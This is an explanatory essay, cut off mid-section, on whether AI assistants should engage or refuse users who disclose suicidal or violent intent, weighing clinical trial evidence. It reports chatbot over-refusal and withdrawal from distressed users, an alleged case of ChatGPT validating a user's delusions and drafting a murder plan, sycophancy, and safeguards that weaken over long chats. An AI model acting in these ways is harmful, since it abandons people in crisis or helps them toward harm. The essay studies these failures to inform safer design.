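# When an AI assistant should engage rather than refuse users who express harmful intent

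## What engaging and refusing mean when a user voices harmful intent

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose chatbots that use a large language model to reply to whatever a person types. People use them for recipes and homework, and some users also tell them that they want to die or hurt someone. Harmful intent means a user's stated wish, urge or plan to injure or kill themselves or someone else. Its most studied form is suicidal ideation, which means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Enough users mention such thoughts that OpenAI routinely tests its new models on them. Public debate about how an assistant should respond is usually about whether it should engage with these users or refuse them.

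The labels "engage" and "refuse" are too coarse to separate good replies from bad ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who has lost a job, cannot pay the rent, and asks in the same message where to buy an ordinary item that could be used for self-harm. In the approved reply, the assistant expresses concern for the user's safety, points to a crisis line and leaves the shopping question unanswered. In the reply marked as a violation, the assistant sympathises just as warmly but then lists the shops. A one-line refusal would also have withheld that information, but it would have given the user nothing else. The approved reply both engages with the user and refuses the request, so it shares one label with the dangerous reply and the other with the unhelpful one.

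The disclosure also changes what the request means. Nearly everyone who asks for a shop's address has a harmless reason. OpenAI wants its models to decline once a user has indicated illicit intent, even if they would have given another user the same information. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to read a request in light of earlier signs of distress or intent, and then to refuse the request, de-escalate (lower the person's agitation and the chance that they act) and guide them toward support. OpenAI treats refusing, de-escalating and guiding as distinct steps.

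### The parts of a response

A finer division yields at least seven parts, and an assistant can supply almost any of them without the others.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) divides acknowledging a disclosure into naming the danger and expressing empathy. In the study, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one suicide risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and then labeled its replies. The model expressed empathy almost every time, but when a client opened by mentioning past suicidal thoughts, the estimated chance that it named the risk was 27%.

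An assistant can also ask about intent, either to check on the user's safety or to decide whether to comply with a request. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes Question, Persuade, Refer, a method for training members of the public to step in. The method begins with direct questions about whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan. OpenAI's *Model Spec* bars the assistant from asking users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to comply. The two positions are compatible, since asking about someone's safety is different from screening a request. But a developer who trains a model hard against screening questions could end up with one that never asks about safety either. The purpose of a question about weapons matters too. OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that asks a would-be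 shooter whether they own a gun and offers advice on getting one, whereas a crisis worker might ask about a gun to help put it out of reach.

An assistant can also withhold operational help, which is information, planning or encouragement that makes a harmful act easier or more likely. A reply that contains no facts can still be operational help if it encourages the act. Companies draw the line differently for different users. For example, *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will cut practical weapons information for under-18s. Challenging the plan goes further than withholding help. Saltz and Leibowicz describe clinicians who accept that a patient feels like a burden and then invite the patient to look at the evidence for that belief.

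Referral means pointing the user to a crisis line, clinician, trusted person or specialist programme. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, is not a safety plan. A safety plan is a document that a clinician and patient write together, listing warning signs, coping strategies, contacts and ways to limit access to lethal means. People also turn referrals down. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 scripted conversations each. It counted how many times the simulated user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help, and separately scored whether the chatbot asked about the user's safety.

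A response to harmful intent can also include ending the conversation or reporting the user. Anthropic lets Claude end some persistently abusive chats, but directs it not to do so where a user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that the company had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Reporting means telling police, family or another third party about the user's intent, and a company can do it whether or not the chat continues. Anthropic has also reported a user. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. As of early 2026, however,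 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police, and OpenAI had cited users' privacy as its reason for not doing so.

### Refusing the request and withdrawing from the person

Most of the dispute is about the difference between refusing a request and withdrawing from the person, which the word "refusal" blurs. Refusing the request means declining to give a particular piece of help while still responding to the person. Withdrawal means ceasing to respond to the person, whether through a bare refusal, a referral given in place of a reply, or an ended conversation. Engagement means responding to the person and what they disclosed by acknowledging it, asking about it, and continuing to talk. An assistant can therefore engage and refuse the request in the same reply. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to do roughly that, withholding self-harm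 instructions while shifting into supportive language. It calls the general technique of declining the unsafe part of a request and helping with the rest "safe completion."

Engagement and refusal are easiest to confuse when a reply refers the user elsewhere for help. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, coded the replies of eight language models to social-media posts about suicide and self-harm. They counted a referral as a form of refusal only when it replaced a substantive answer, not when a phone number came at the end of an attentive reply. OpenAI similarly marks two sample replies to a user who says they might kill themselves as violations, one that consists of a disclaimer and a hotline number and one that changes the subject. It is more lenient about refusals when a user voices violent intent. If a sample user writes only "I want to shoot someone", OpenAI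 treats a bare refusal as a minor issue, and the reply it approves only suggests talking to someone and makes an open offer of help.

A model can also withdraw gradually. OLMo-2-32b invited the fictional clients to keep talking in only 14% of its replies, and Judd and colleagues estimate that such an invitation was about a sixth as likely after seven disclosures as after the first. Over those disclosures, the model became more likely to name the risk. It would have scored close to full marks on a checklist that covered only sympathy and general advice to seek help.

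A reply that engages can still be unsafe. When Goel and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, labels for the suicidal themes in Reddit posts, its refusals of all kinds fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. But the share of its replies with at least one flagged fault, such as inattention, wrong information or uncritical agreement, rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Another language model flagged the faults, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the increase still counts against treating fewer refusals as the goal.

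### Four kinds of user, two worries

What counts as a good reply depends on who is writing. Some users disclose and ask for nothing. The person who writes only that they want to shoot someone has made no request, so "I can't help with that" answers a question nobody asked. (Over-refusal, a model's refusal of an acceptable message because it resembles a harmful one, is the usual name for errors of this family.)

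Others are ambivalent and want help. Saltz and Leibowicz note that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and that some avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* adds that some users prefer talking to the AI and do not want to be passed to a human. If the assistant gives these users a referral instead of a reply, they may well not seek help elsewhere.

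The case for withholding is clearest when a user asks for the means to cause harm, whether the user's distress is obvious, as with the user who had lost a job, or hidden. A few users are fixed on a plan or a target. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, the police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty. He had claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, so even a plan that specific did not show how close he was to acting.

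These categories describe a user at one moment, and people move between them. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that suicidal risk can rise and fall within one conversation. Even clinicians who know a patient's history predict suicide poorly, and an assistant that classifies users from a few lines of text will misclassify some of them.

Leibowicz and Saltz (2026), in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, argue that a blanket refusal to discuss mental health could abandon a person at the moment of disclosure and waste a chance to direct them to life-saving support. Judd and colleagues suggest that many people confide in chatbots because they expect no stigma, so a model that backs away after the disclosure may confirm what they feared from other people. They infer this from research on stigma between humans; their study included no suicidal users.

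The other worry is that talking with the assistant gives users the means to cause harm, validates their intent or lets them rehearse the act. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for killing him. The allegation is unproven, but two known weaknesses could lead to such an outcome. Training on human ratings favours agreeable replies, a tendency known as sycophancy, and OpenAI has found that its safeguards weaken over long exchanges. Rehearsal is the vaguest of the three worries, but someone who goes over a plan every night may be growing used to it.

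The worries about engaging and refusing conflict less than the public debate suggests. An assistant can refuse to provide the means for harm and still keep talking with the user. It is harder to avoid validating the user's intent or letting them rehearse it, because both can happen without the assistant giving any technical help, and the bluntest remedy is to end the chat.

### What each kind of study can show

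In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different responses at random. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the response is the likely cause. Sometimes researchers assign whole places instead of individuals. In *The PRINTEMPS study*, Gandré, Le Jeannic and colleagues (2020) planned to randomly assign 34 French localities to different levels of publicity for a suicide-prevention app.

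In a natural experiment, researchers compare people on either side of a change they didn't control, such as a hotline opening in one region before another or a law changing on a known date. Because people weren't randomly assigned, the conclusion depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same course without the change. A recession or a second reform in the same year can make that assumption false.

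A before-and-after evaluation follows people through a programme with no comparison group. People tend to seek help at their worst, so many would have improved without the programme. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* reviews a study in which the proportion of a service's users reporting suicidal ideation fell by 55% over time. The study had a comparison group, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Without that group, evaluators could have credited the service with the whole fall.

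In a simulated-user test, researchers or clinicians send a model scripted or role-played messages and score its replies. These tests are quick, and they can cover situations in which experimenting on a real person would be wrong. But Judd and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both concede that the tests don't show what a person in crisis would do after reading the replies.

### Rare outcomes and their substitutes

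Deaths and attacks matter most, and trials can hardly measure them. Gandré and colleagues estimated that 0.215% of residents attempt or die by suicide in a year, and they hoped to detect a fall to 0.190%. A simple two-group trial of individuals would need 1,229,350 participants. The standard formula for the size of each group shows why:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and the z terms (about 2.24 and 0.84) reflect how much risk of a false alarm or a missed effect the researchers will accept. The gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the sample. With about 615,000 people in each group, the researchers would be trying to distinguish about 1,320 suicidal acts in one group from about 1,170 in the other. For deaths alone, at the French rate of 13.8 per 100,000, the same formula gives a sample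 of roughly 19 million people.

Recruiting people already at high risk reduces the number of participants a trial of suicide attempts needs, but that number can still be large. The protocol *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* called for 19,500 patients in three groups to detect a 25% fall in attempts, although researchers expected about 4% of the patients to attempt suicide within 18 months. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, a trial that scored suicidal thoughts on a rating scale, aimed for 570 participants. Such a trial can be smaller because every participant's score adds information, whereas nearly all the information in a trial of attempts comes from the few people who make one.

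Studies therefore rely on substitutes such as reported distress. In the review of programmes for men, nine studies measured suicidal ideation and one reported deaths, with none in either group. Even the substitutes vary, and *Clinical Trial Evidence on Suicide Risk Assessment and Prevention Strategies* finds no consistent definition of how large a change matters to patients. A deeper problem is that most people with suicidal thoughts never die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four in every hundred people at high risk will do so over the next couple of years. The hundred could improve on average without any benefit to those three or four.

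The people at highest risk may also be missing from the sample. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* notes that drug trials usually exclude acutely suicidal people, and *Decreased suicide rates in recent antidepressant clinical trials* raises the possibility that better screening now excludes even people at moderate risk. Mass attacks are far rarer than suicides, and nobody can recruit a sample of future attackers, so research on violence relies on reported anger, support for violence, or re-arrest instead.

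Even with a workable substitute, few studies compare engagement directly with refusal. Most ethics boards would object to assigning people who have just disclosed suicidal thoughts to a bare refusal. Human services offer no ready comparison either, because crisis lines exist to answer calls, and trials of outreach or therapy typically use ordinary care or a waiting list as the control. Neither control much resembles a refusal seconds after a disclosure. AI companies have many examples of both responses in their logs, but Leibowicz and Saltz complain that independent researchers lack the access needed to study them. A company could randomly assign users to one of two replies that clinicians consider equally acceptable, one with a question about safety and one without, and count how many people in each group contact a crisis line.

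## Controlled studies with suicidal people

Many doctors avoid asking about suicide for fear of putting the idea into a patient's head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary-care physicians, 23% of whom would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients because of that worry. In another survey, of 103 general practitioners in England, a third thought such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. A developer who shared this fear would train a model to avoid the subject. Researchers can test the fear in a proper trial, because an ethics board that would never let them give a suicidal person a bare refusal may well let them leave some questions out of a questionnaire.

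### Whether asking plants the idea

Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, gave 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State two surveys, two days apart. They randomised whole classes, so that 1,172 students were asked about suicide in the first survey and 1,170 were not. In the second survey, which asked everyone about suicide, 4.7% of the first group and 3.9% of the second reported suicidal ideation, a difference easily explained by chance (P = .49). The groups' distress scores barely differed, either straight after the first survey or two days later. A rough calculation, which treats students as if they had been randomised individually, puts the true effect on ideation between a fall of 0.8 percentage points and a rise of 2.4, so the trial rules out a large effect but not a small one.

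The students of greatest concern did no worse when asked about suicide. Among depressed students, those who saw the questions were less distressed than those who did not (P = .01). Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who saw the questions were less suicidal (P = .02). PsychiatryOnline reported that 18.9% of the depressed students who saw the questions expressed suicidal ideation, compared with 23.8% of those who did not, and quoted Gould's suggestion that being asked may have been a relief. These were small subgroups within a larger trial, so the results suggest a benefit but do not establish one.

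Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013 and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation in any of them. They also suggested that talking about suicide may reduce it, but their evidence for this is weaker. Several of the papers did not test the effect of asking about suicide. One evaluated a school education programme, and another tested a telephone call to people who had recently attempted suicide. Dazzi and colleagues also reported lower distress among all the students Gould had questioned, when she had found it only among the depressed ones.

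A later review, DeCou and Schumann's *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), combined 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, by Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), combined 18 studies. It found a small drop in ideation after people were exposed to suicide-related questions or material (g = −0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation), along with lower odds of suicidal behaviour (odds ratio 0.714). But the drop in ideation was a before-and-after change, which might have happened without the questions. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who were not. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, and called for more trials with a low risk of bias.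 On this evidence, asking about suicide is safe on average, but its benefit is unproven.

Some people may react badly to questions about suicide even when a study finds no harm on average. Harris and Goh, in *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, randomised 259 people to an intensive set of questions about suicide and death or to a quality-of-life questionnaire. The groups did not differ overall, but 24% of participants reacted negatively and 20% positively. In a study of women with borderline personality disorder that Dazzi and colleagues describe, suicidality rose during 16.4% of 764 assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%. A published reply to Dazzi and colleagues, *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, objects that nobody can rule out that a particular participant will decide to die after being questioned. That is true, but the same risk cannot be ruled out for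 people who are never questioned.

The worry is weakest when a user has already written that they want to die, because a question cannot introduce a thought the user has just stated. It matters more when a user has only hinted. The school trial is helpful there because most of its students were not suicidal. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomised trial in London general practices, also helps, because screening people with signs of depression did not appear to make them feel that life was not worth living. An assistant might also ask many times over weeks. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* followed patients through 28 days of repeated surveys and found no sign of overall harm, although a few patients complained and the study had no comparison group.

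### How trained helpers talk

Trials provide much less evidence about how a helper should continue the conversation after asking about suicide than about asking itself. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, found 33 studies of crisis lines with usable outcomes. Two were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated only one of them better than "high risk of bias".

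That trial, by Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013), tested Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a course sold by LivingWorks. The researchers randomly assigned 17 centres in the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline to different training schedules and used centres still waiting for the course as the comparison. Monitors who did not know which counsellors had taken the course listened silently to 1,507 calls between June 2008 and December 2009 and rated how each caller changed. Hoffberg and colleagues report that callers who reached an ASIST-trained counsellor had higher odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). They also had higher odds of seeming less overwhelmed (1.46), more hopeful (1.35) and less depressed (1.31).

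If 40% of callers to an untrained counsellor ended the call less suicidal, an odds ratio of 1.74 would imply about 54% with a trained one. That is a smaller difference than the ratio may suggest, but it would still be a worthwhile gain from a short course.

According to *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary by the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, counsellors trained in ASIST kept callers on the line longer. They more often explored callers' reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, and they talked more about friends, relatives and other informal support. They were no more likely than other counsellors to show empathy, build rapport or let callers talk about their feelings. They also didn't ask more often about suicide plans or past attempts, which counsellors in both groups too often neglected to do.

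Counsellors in the two groups showed similar empathy, but their callers fared differently, so warmth alone may be a poor way to judge a chatbot. One difference was that the trained counsellors did more to keep people talking. OLMo-2-32b's responses were sympathetic but seldom encouraged people to continue.

The study doesn't show which of the changed behaviours helped callers, because the researchers randomised the course as a package. Callers who were already improving may also have been readier to discuss reasons for living, so the discussion may not have caused the improvement. The design therefore can't support the assertion by LivingWorks (2016) that the study proved the course's unique features effective. LivingWorks also points out that risk assessment did not correlate with callers' outcomes. But counsellors ask about plans partly to find the rare caller in immediate danger, and one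 such caller would barely change an average mood rating.

A Dutch study is closer to the chatbot case because the counsellors typed their replies. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) compared the helpline's usual method with motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change. In the usual method, counsellors build rapport, clarify the visitor's story, set a goal, work it out and then close the conversation. Counsellors used this method first and switched to motivational interviewing after about seven hours of workshops, so the order of the two methods was not random. Among 756 visitors, suicidal ideation lessened under both methods, and the difference was close to zero (0.03 on a seven-point scale, 95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.30).

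The counsellors mostly used the right techniques but drew out too few of the visitors' own reasons for change, so a longer course might have produced better results. The sample also excludes anyone who skipped the questionnaire after the chat or whose chat lasted under 20 minutes, and these may be the people the conversation didn't help. The study gives developers no reason to expect that naming a particular counselling style in a model's instructions will work better than a competent, structured conversation.

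### Contact that asks nothing in return

Some of the people at highest risk refuse help, much as some chatbot users turn down every referral. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto designed a trial for them. *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) describes 3,005 people admitted to nine psychiatric facilities in San Francisco between 1969 and 1974 because of depression or suicidal states. A month after discharge, 843 of them had declined further treatment or dropped out of it. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of these patients to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

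The letters came from the staff member who had interviewed the patient in hospital. In a typical letter, the staff member hoped that things were going well and said the staff would be glad to hear back, without asking for information or urging treatment. Staff typed each letter individually, varied the wording and responded to anything the patient had written. They sent each patient 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and every three months by the end.

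After two years, 7 people in the letter group (1.8%) and 16 in the other group (3.5%) had died by suicide. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, and got p = .043. An ordinary two-tailed test would roughly double that figure, putting it above the usual .05 threshold. By five years the counts were 15 (3.9%) and 21 (4.6%), no longer a significant difference, and by year 14 the rates had converged. The most famous result in this field therefore rests on 23 deaths and a lenient statistical test, though it is still remarkable that such a small gesture produced any visible difference in deaths. About a quarter of the recipients wrote back appreciatively, including one who called the writer the most persistent "son of a bitch" the patient had ever met, while eleven asked for the letters to stop.

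In the same study, 6.2% of the 1,939 patients who accepted treatment died by suicide within five years, a higher rate than in either group that had refused it. Motto and Bostrom suspect that the treated patients had more severe and longer-lasting illness. A company that used chat logs to compare users who kept talking to its assistant with users who left could easily conclude that engagement causes or prevents suicide, when the difference between the groups had nothing to do with the assistant's replies.

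An older SPRC report identified only two randomised trials that had reduced suicide deaths, this one and a 2008 trial by Fleischmann and colleagues. Both followed up with people after they left acute care. Later trials of brief contact have had mixed results. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* lists an Iranian trial in which postcards reduced suicide attempts over a year, another Iranian trial in which telephone calls did not, and a small British trial in which people who received letters, calls and a leaflet had more repeat hospital visits for self-harm. The British researchers thought the contact might have made people more willing to go to hospital, which would raise the count even if self-harm had not increased.

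In France, Messiah, Notredame and colleagues (2019) reanalysed data from a 23-hospital trial that had been inconclusive when participants were analysed in their randomly assigned groups (*Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm*). *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* reports that the Contact+Connect trial found no significant effect on men's suicidal ideation or attempts.

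Text messages have done somewhat better. *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes a trial in which suicidal military personnel who received caring texts were less likely to report any suicidal thoughts over 12 months, and made fewer attempts, than those in usual care. But the texts did not change how likely participants were to have current suicidal thoughts at follow-up, one of the outcomes the researchers set out to improve.

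The largest evaluation, *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024), found no effect on suicide attempts. The US Veterans Crisis Line mailed callers nine cards over a year. The researchers randomised only whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the cards, and the choice of signer made no difference. To assess the cards themselves, they compared recipients with veterans who had called before the programme began or had given too little information to be enrolled. Within a year, 7.7% of recipients and 7.8% of the comparison group had attempted suicide (adjusted hazard ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09).

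Reger and colleagues also report that recipients used more mental health care, with a hazard ratio of 1.19 for outpatient visits. This finding is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests, because the increase appears only after statistical adjustment and the pandemic overlapped with the comparison period. In the raw figures, fewer recipients (70.9%) than non-recipients (75.1%) had an outpatient visit.

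Two differences may help explain why letters worked in San Francisco but not for veterans. Motto's patients heard from someone who had interviewed them for two to four hours, while the veterans heard from a stranger. Motto's control group had also refused treatment, whereas most veterans in both groups were already in treatment. No trial has tested these differences separately.

Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of letters, crisis cards, calls and postcards. They found no significant reduction in the proportion of people who harmed themselves again (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.04), although the number of repeat episodes per person fell by about a third. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes outreach messages as promising but inconsistent.

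### The safety plan

A caring letter leaves the person to decide what to do in the next crisis. The safety plan, which the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed, settles that in advance. It uses the patient's own words and has six steps:

1. The patient lists warning signs, meaning the thoughts, moods or situations that usually come before a crisis.
2. The patient lists things they can do alone to take their mind off suicidal thoughts, such as going for a walk.
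3. The patient names people and places that offer distraction. They need not tell anyone there about the crisis.
4. The patient names friends or relatives whom they would tell, and ask for help.
5. Clinician and patient write down professionals and services to contact, including a crisis line and an emergency department.
6. They agree on how to make the patient's surroundings safer by putting lethal means out of reach, often with a relative's help.

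In a crisis, the patient works down the list until the danger passes, or goes straight to the professionals if the danger is already acute. The order matters because the patient can take the first steps in the middle of the night without having to explain themselves to anyone.

The main evidence comes from Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), who compared nine emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff at five of them wrote safety plans with suicidal patients and then telephoned them at least twice to check on risk and revise the plan, while the other four gave usual care. Over six months, 36 of 1,186 patients with a plan (3.0%) showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of 454 in usual care (5.3%), an odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). Patients with a plan also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

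This study was not randomised, so the hospitals may have differed in their patients, their staff or the care available nearby. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the telephone calls.

Randomised evidence on this kind of planning is limited. Bryan and colleagues (2017) assigned 97 US soldiers either to write a similar crisis plan or to make a "contract for safety", a promise not to attempt suicide. Over six months, an estimated 5% of the soldiers with a plan attempted suicide, compared with 19% of those who had made the promise. The difference is large, but it is based on eight attempts. A chatbot that gets a user to make such a promise and then moves on would be using the approach that had worse results in this trial.

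Boudreaux and colleagues (2023) randomised the order in which eight emergency departments began a package to improve suicide care, including safety planning. The share of patients who died by suicide or needed suicide-related acute care within six months was 21% before the package, 22% while staff were introducing it and 15% once it was in place. The share may not have fallen sooner because staff needed time to learn, although other changes over those years could have contributed to the fall.

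Nuij and colleagues (2021) pooled six studies of safety planning and similar methods and found a relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behaviour but no significant effect on suicidal ideation. They included the 2018 comparison, so their estimate shares some of its weaknesses. A plan would be expected to affect behaviour more than thoughts, because it gives people something else to do while the thoughts last. The result also suggests that an assistant's developers could miss a real benefit if they measured only whether users felt less suicidal.

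### Talking about suicide or about something else

Clinicians can also treat the depression and hope that the suicidal thoughts ease as it improves. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, most depressed patients with suicidal ideation receive this kind of care in practice, and trials of psychological treatment often exclude suicidal people. An assistant does something similar when it responds to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with advice about sleep and exercise.

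Sentio University's *New Sentio Research*, a summary of the study by Judd and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis that found interventions aimed explicitly at suicidality consistently more effective than those that avoided the subject. Meerwijk and colleagues (2016) found less decisive evidence. Immediately after treatment, direct interventions had reduced suicides and attempts relative to their control groups (odds ratio 0.62) and indirect ones had not clearly done so (0.93), but the difference between the two was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). At longer follow-up, both had reduced suicides and attempts relative to their controls, and their odds ratios were closer (0.65 and 0.82).

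These comparisons are between separate groups of trials, so the patients, therapists and control conditions differ as well as the treatment. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment* (2025) has the same limitation. In a narrative assessment, a person tells the story of their suicide attempt to help identify what led to it. Trials of therapy without this assessment often showed smaller and less consistent effects, but the researchers acknowledge that only head-to-head trials could show that the assessment caused the difference. On balance, the evidence favours addressing suicide directly, although nobody has measured the size of the advantage well.

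### The distance from these trials to a chatbot

Nearly every effect above came from trained people working within an organisation. The Dutch counsellors had taken a 32-hour workshop on their usual method, received regular supervision and could consult a senior colleague during a chat. A colleague had already screened each visitor and referred anyone who would not keep away from lethal means to the emergency services. A model can reproduce much of what such a counsellor types, but not the judgement of the counsellor's colleagues and supervisors. It is also unclear whether a kind message means as much when it comes from software. Motto's patients wrote that they were pleased to know someone cared, and a user may not believe that a program cares.

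Much of the evidence on behaviour also comes from interventions that included follow-up. The letters continued for five years and the emergency departments telephoned their patients, whereas an assistant usually waits for the user to come back. These trials therefore cannot show that one good reply prevents an attempt. The ASIST trial supports the idea that a single conversation can leave someone less suicidal by the end, but its monitors stopped rating when the call was over. To study effects on deaths, researchers have had to use natural experiments, such as the opening of the 988 line.

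No comparison group was refused a conversation. Callers who didn't get an ASIST-trained counsellor still spoke to a counsellor, and the Dutch visitors had a conversation of nearly an hour under either method. A null result in such a trial therefore doesn't show that refusing would have worked as well.

Motto's control patients come closest to people from whom a service withdrew, but even they had talked to a staff member for hours and then declined further care themselves. A user who discloses suicidal thoughts and gets a one-line refusal has not had such a conversation or declined any help.

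## Controlled studies with people at risk of harming others

A trial in American schools came closer to testing withdrawal than any of the suicide trials did, because its control schools were much more likely to send away students who had threatened violence.

### Assessing a threat or excluding the student

Under a zero-tolerance policy, a school suspends any student who makes a threat, whatever the student meant by it. *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes an alternative, the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines. Each school trains a team that typically includes an administrator, a police officer based at the school and at least one mental health professional. A student who says "I'm gonna kill you" may be joking, venting anger, looking for a fight or planning a murder, and the team follows a seven-step decision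 tree to work out which. Staff can settle most cases quickly. In more serious cases they try to identify and resolve the conflict behind the threat, and in the most serious they consult law enforcement.

Researchers randomly chose 20 of a school district's 40 schools for immediate training, while the other 20 waited a year. During that year, staff identified 201 students who had made threats, about half of them in each group. In the trained schools, 56% of these students received counselling and staff met the parents of 75%. In the other schools, the figures were 25% and 55%. Trained schools gave long-term suspensions, which the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* defines as lasting more than ten days, to 25% of these students, compared with 49% in the other schools.

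These outcomes describe what the adults did. Staff were trained to counsel more and suspend less, so the trial mainly shows that they followed their training. Cornell and Lovegrove could not compare how many students carried out their threats, because only seven did so in all 40 schools. Even a six-to-one split would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. The trial can't establish that keeping these students in school prevents attacks, or that it is safe. It does suggest that treating every threat as a plan would be wrong about most students, although staff responded to all 201 in some way and nobody knows what the students would have done without a response.

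In an earlier comparison without randomisation, recorded bullying fell from 5.3 to 1.1 infractions per 1,000 students in 23 high schools that adopted the guidelines, while it rose from 1.2 to 2.0 in 26 other schools. But the adopting schools started from such a high level that their rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Cornell and Maeng (2020) disclose in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* that Cornell also developed the guidelines. The National Institute of Justice's *Student Threat Assessment* acknowledges that research on the effects of such programmes has lagged behind their spread.

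Like a zero-tolerance school, an assistant that refuses every user who mentions violence treats people who are joking the same as people who are planning an attack. However, a school team can question the student's friends, call a parent and see the student again the next morning, whereas an assistant has only what the user types. The guidelines also don't support replacing reporting with conversation, since the team includes a police officer.

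### Teaching boys to slow down

The larger trials tested whether a programme could change how people behave in a confrontation. Becoming a Man, which the nonprofit Youth Guidance runs in Chicago schools, opens with an exercise in which one boy holds a ball and his partner has 30 seconds to get it. Nearly every boy tries to take it by force. The group leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball. The boys tend to say that asking would have made them look weak, but their partners tend to say they would have handed it over.

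The exercise draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. Counsellors in Becoming a Man teach boys to check which situation they are in, since a teacher who tells a boy to sit down is not challenging him in the way a stranger on the street might be. The counsellors don't tell boys never to fight, because in some neighbourhoods a boy who never pushes back becomes a target.

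*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomised trials of the programme. The first, in 2009–10, included 2,740 boys in 18 schools and offered some of them 27 weekly group sessions, after-school sports with coaches trained in parts of the curriculum, or both. The second, in 2013–15, included 2,064 boys in nine high schools and extended the curriculum to up to 45 sessions over two years. About half of the boys offered the programme attended at least once, and in the first trial those who attended averaged 13 sessions.

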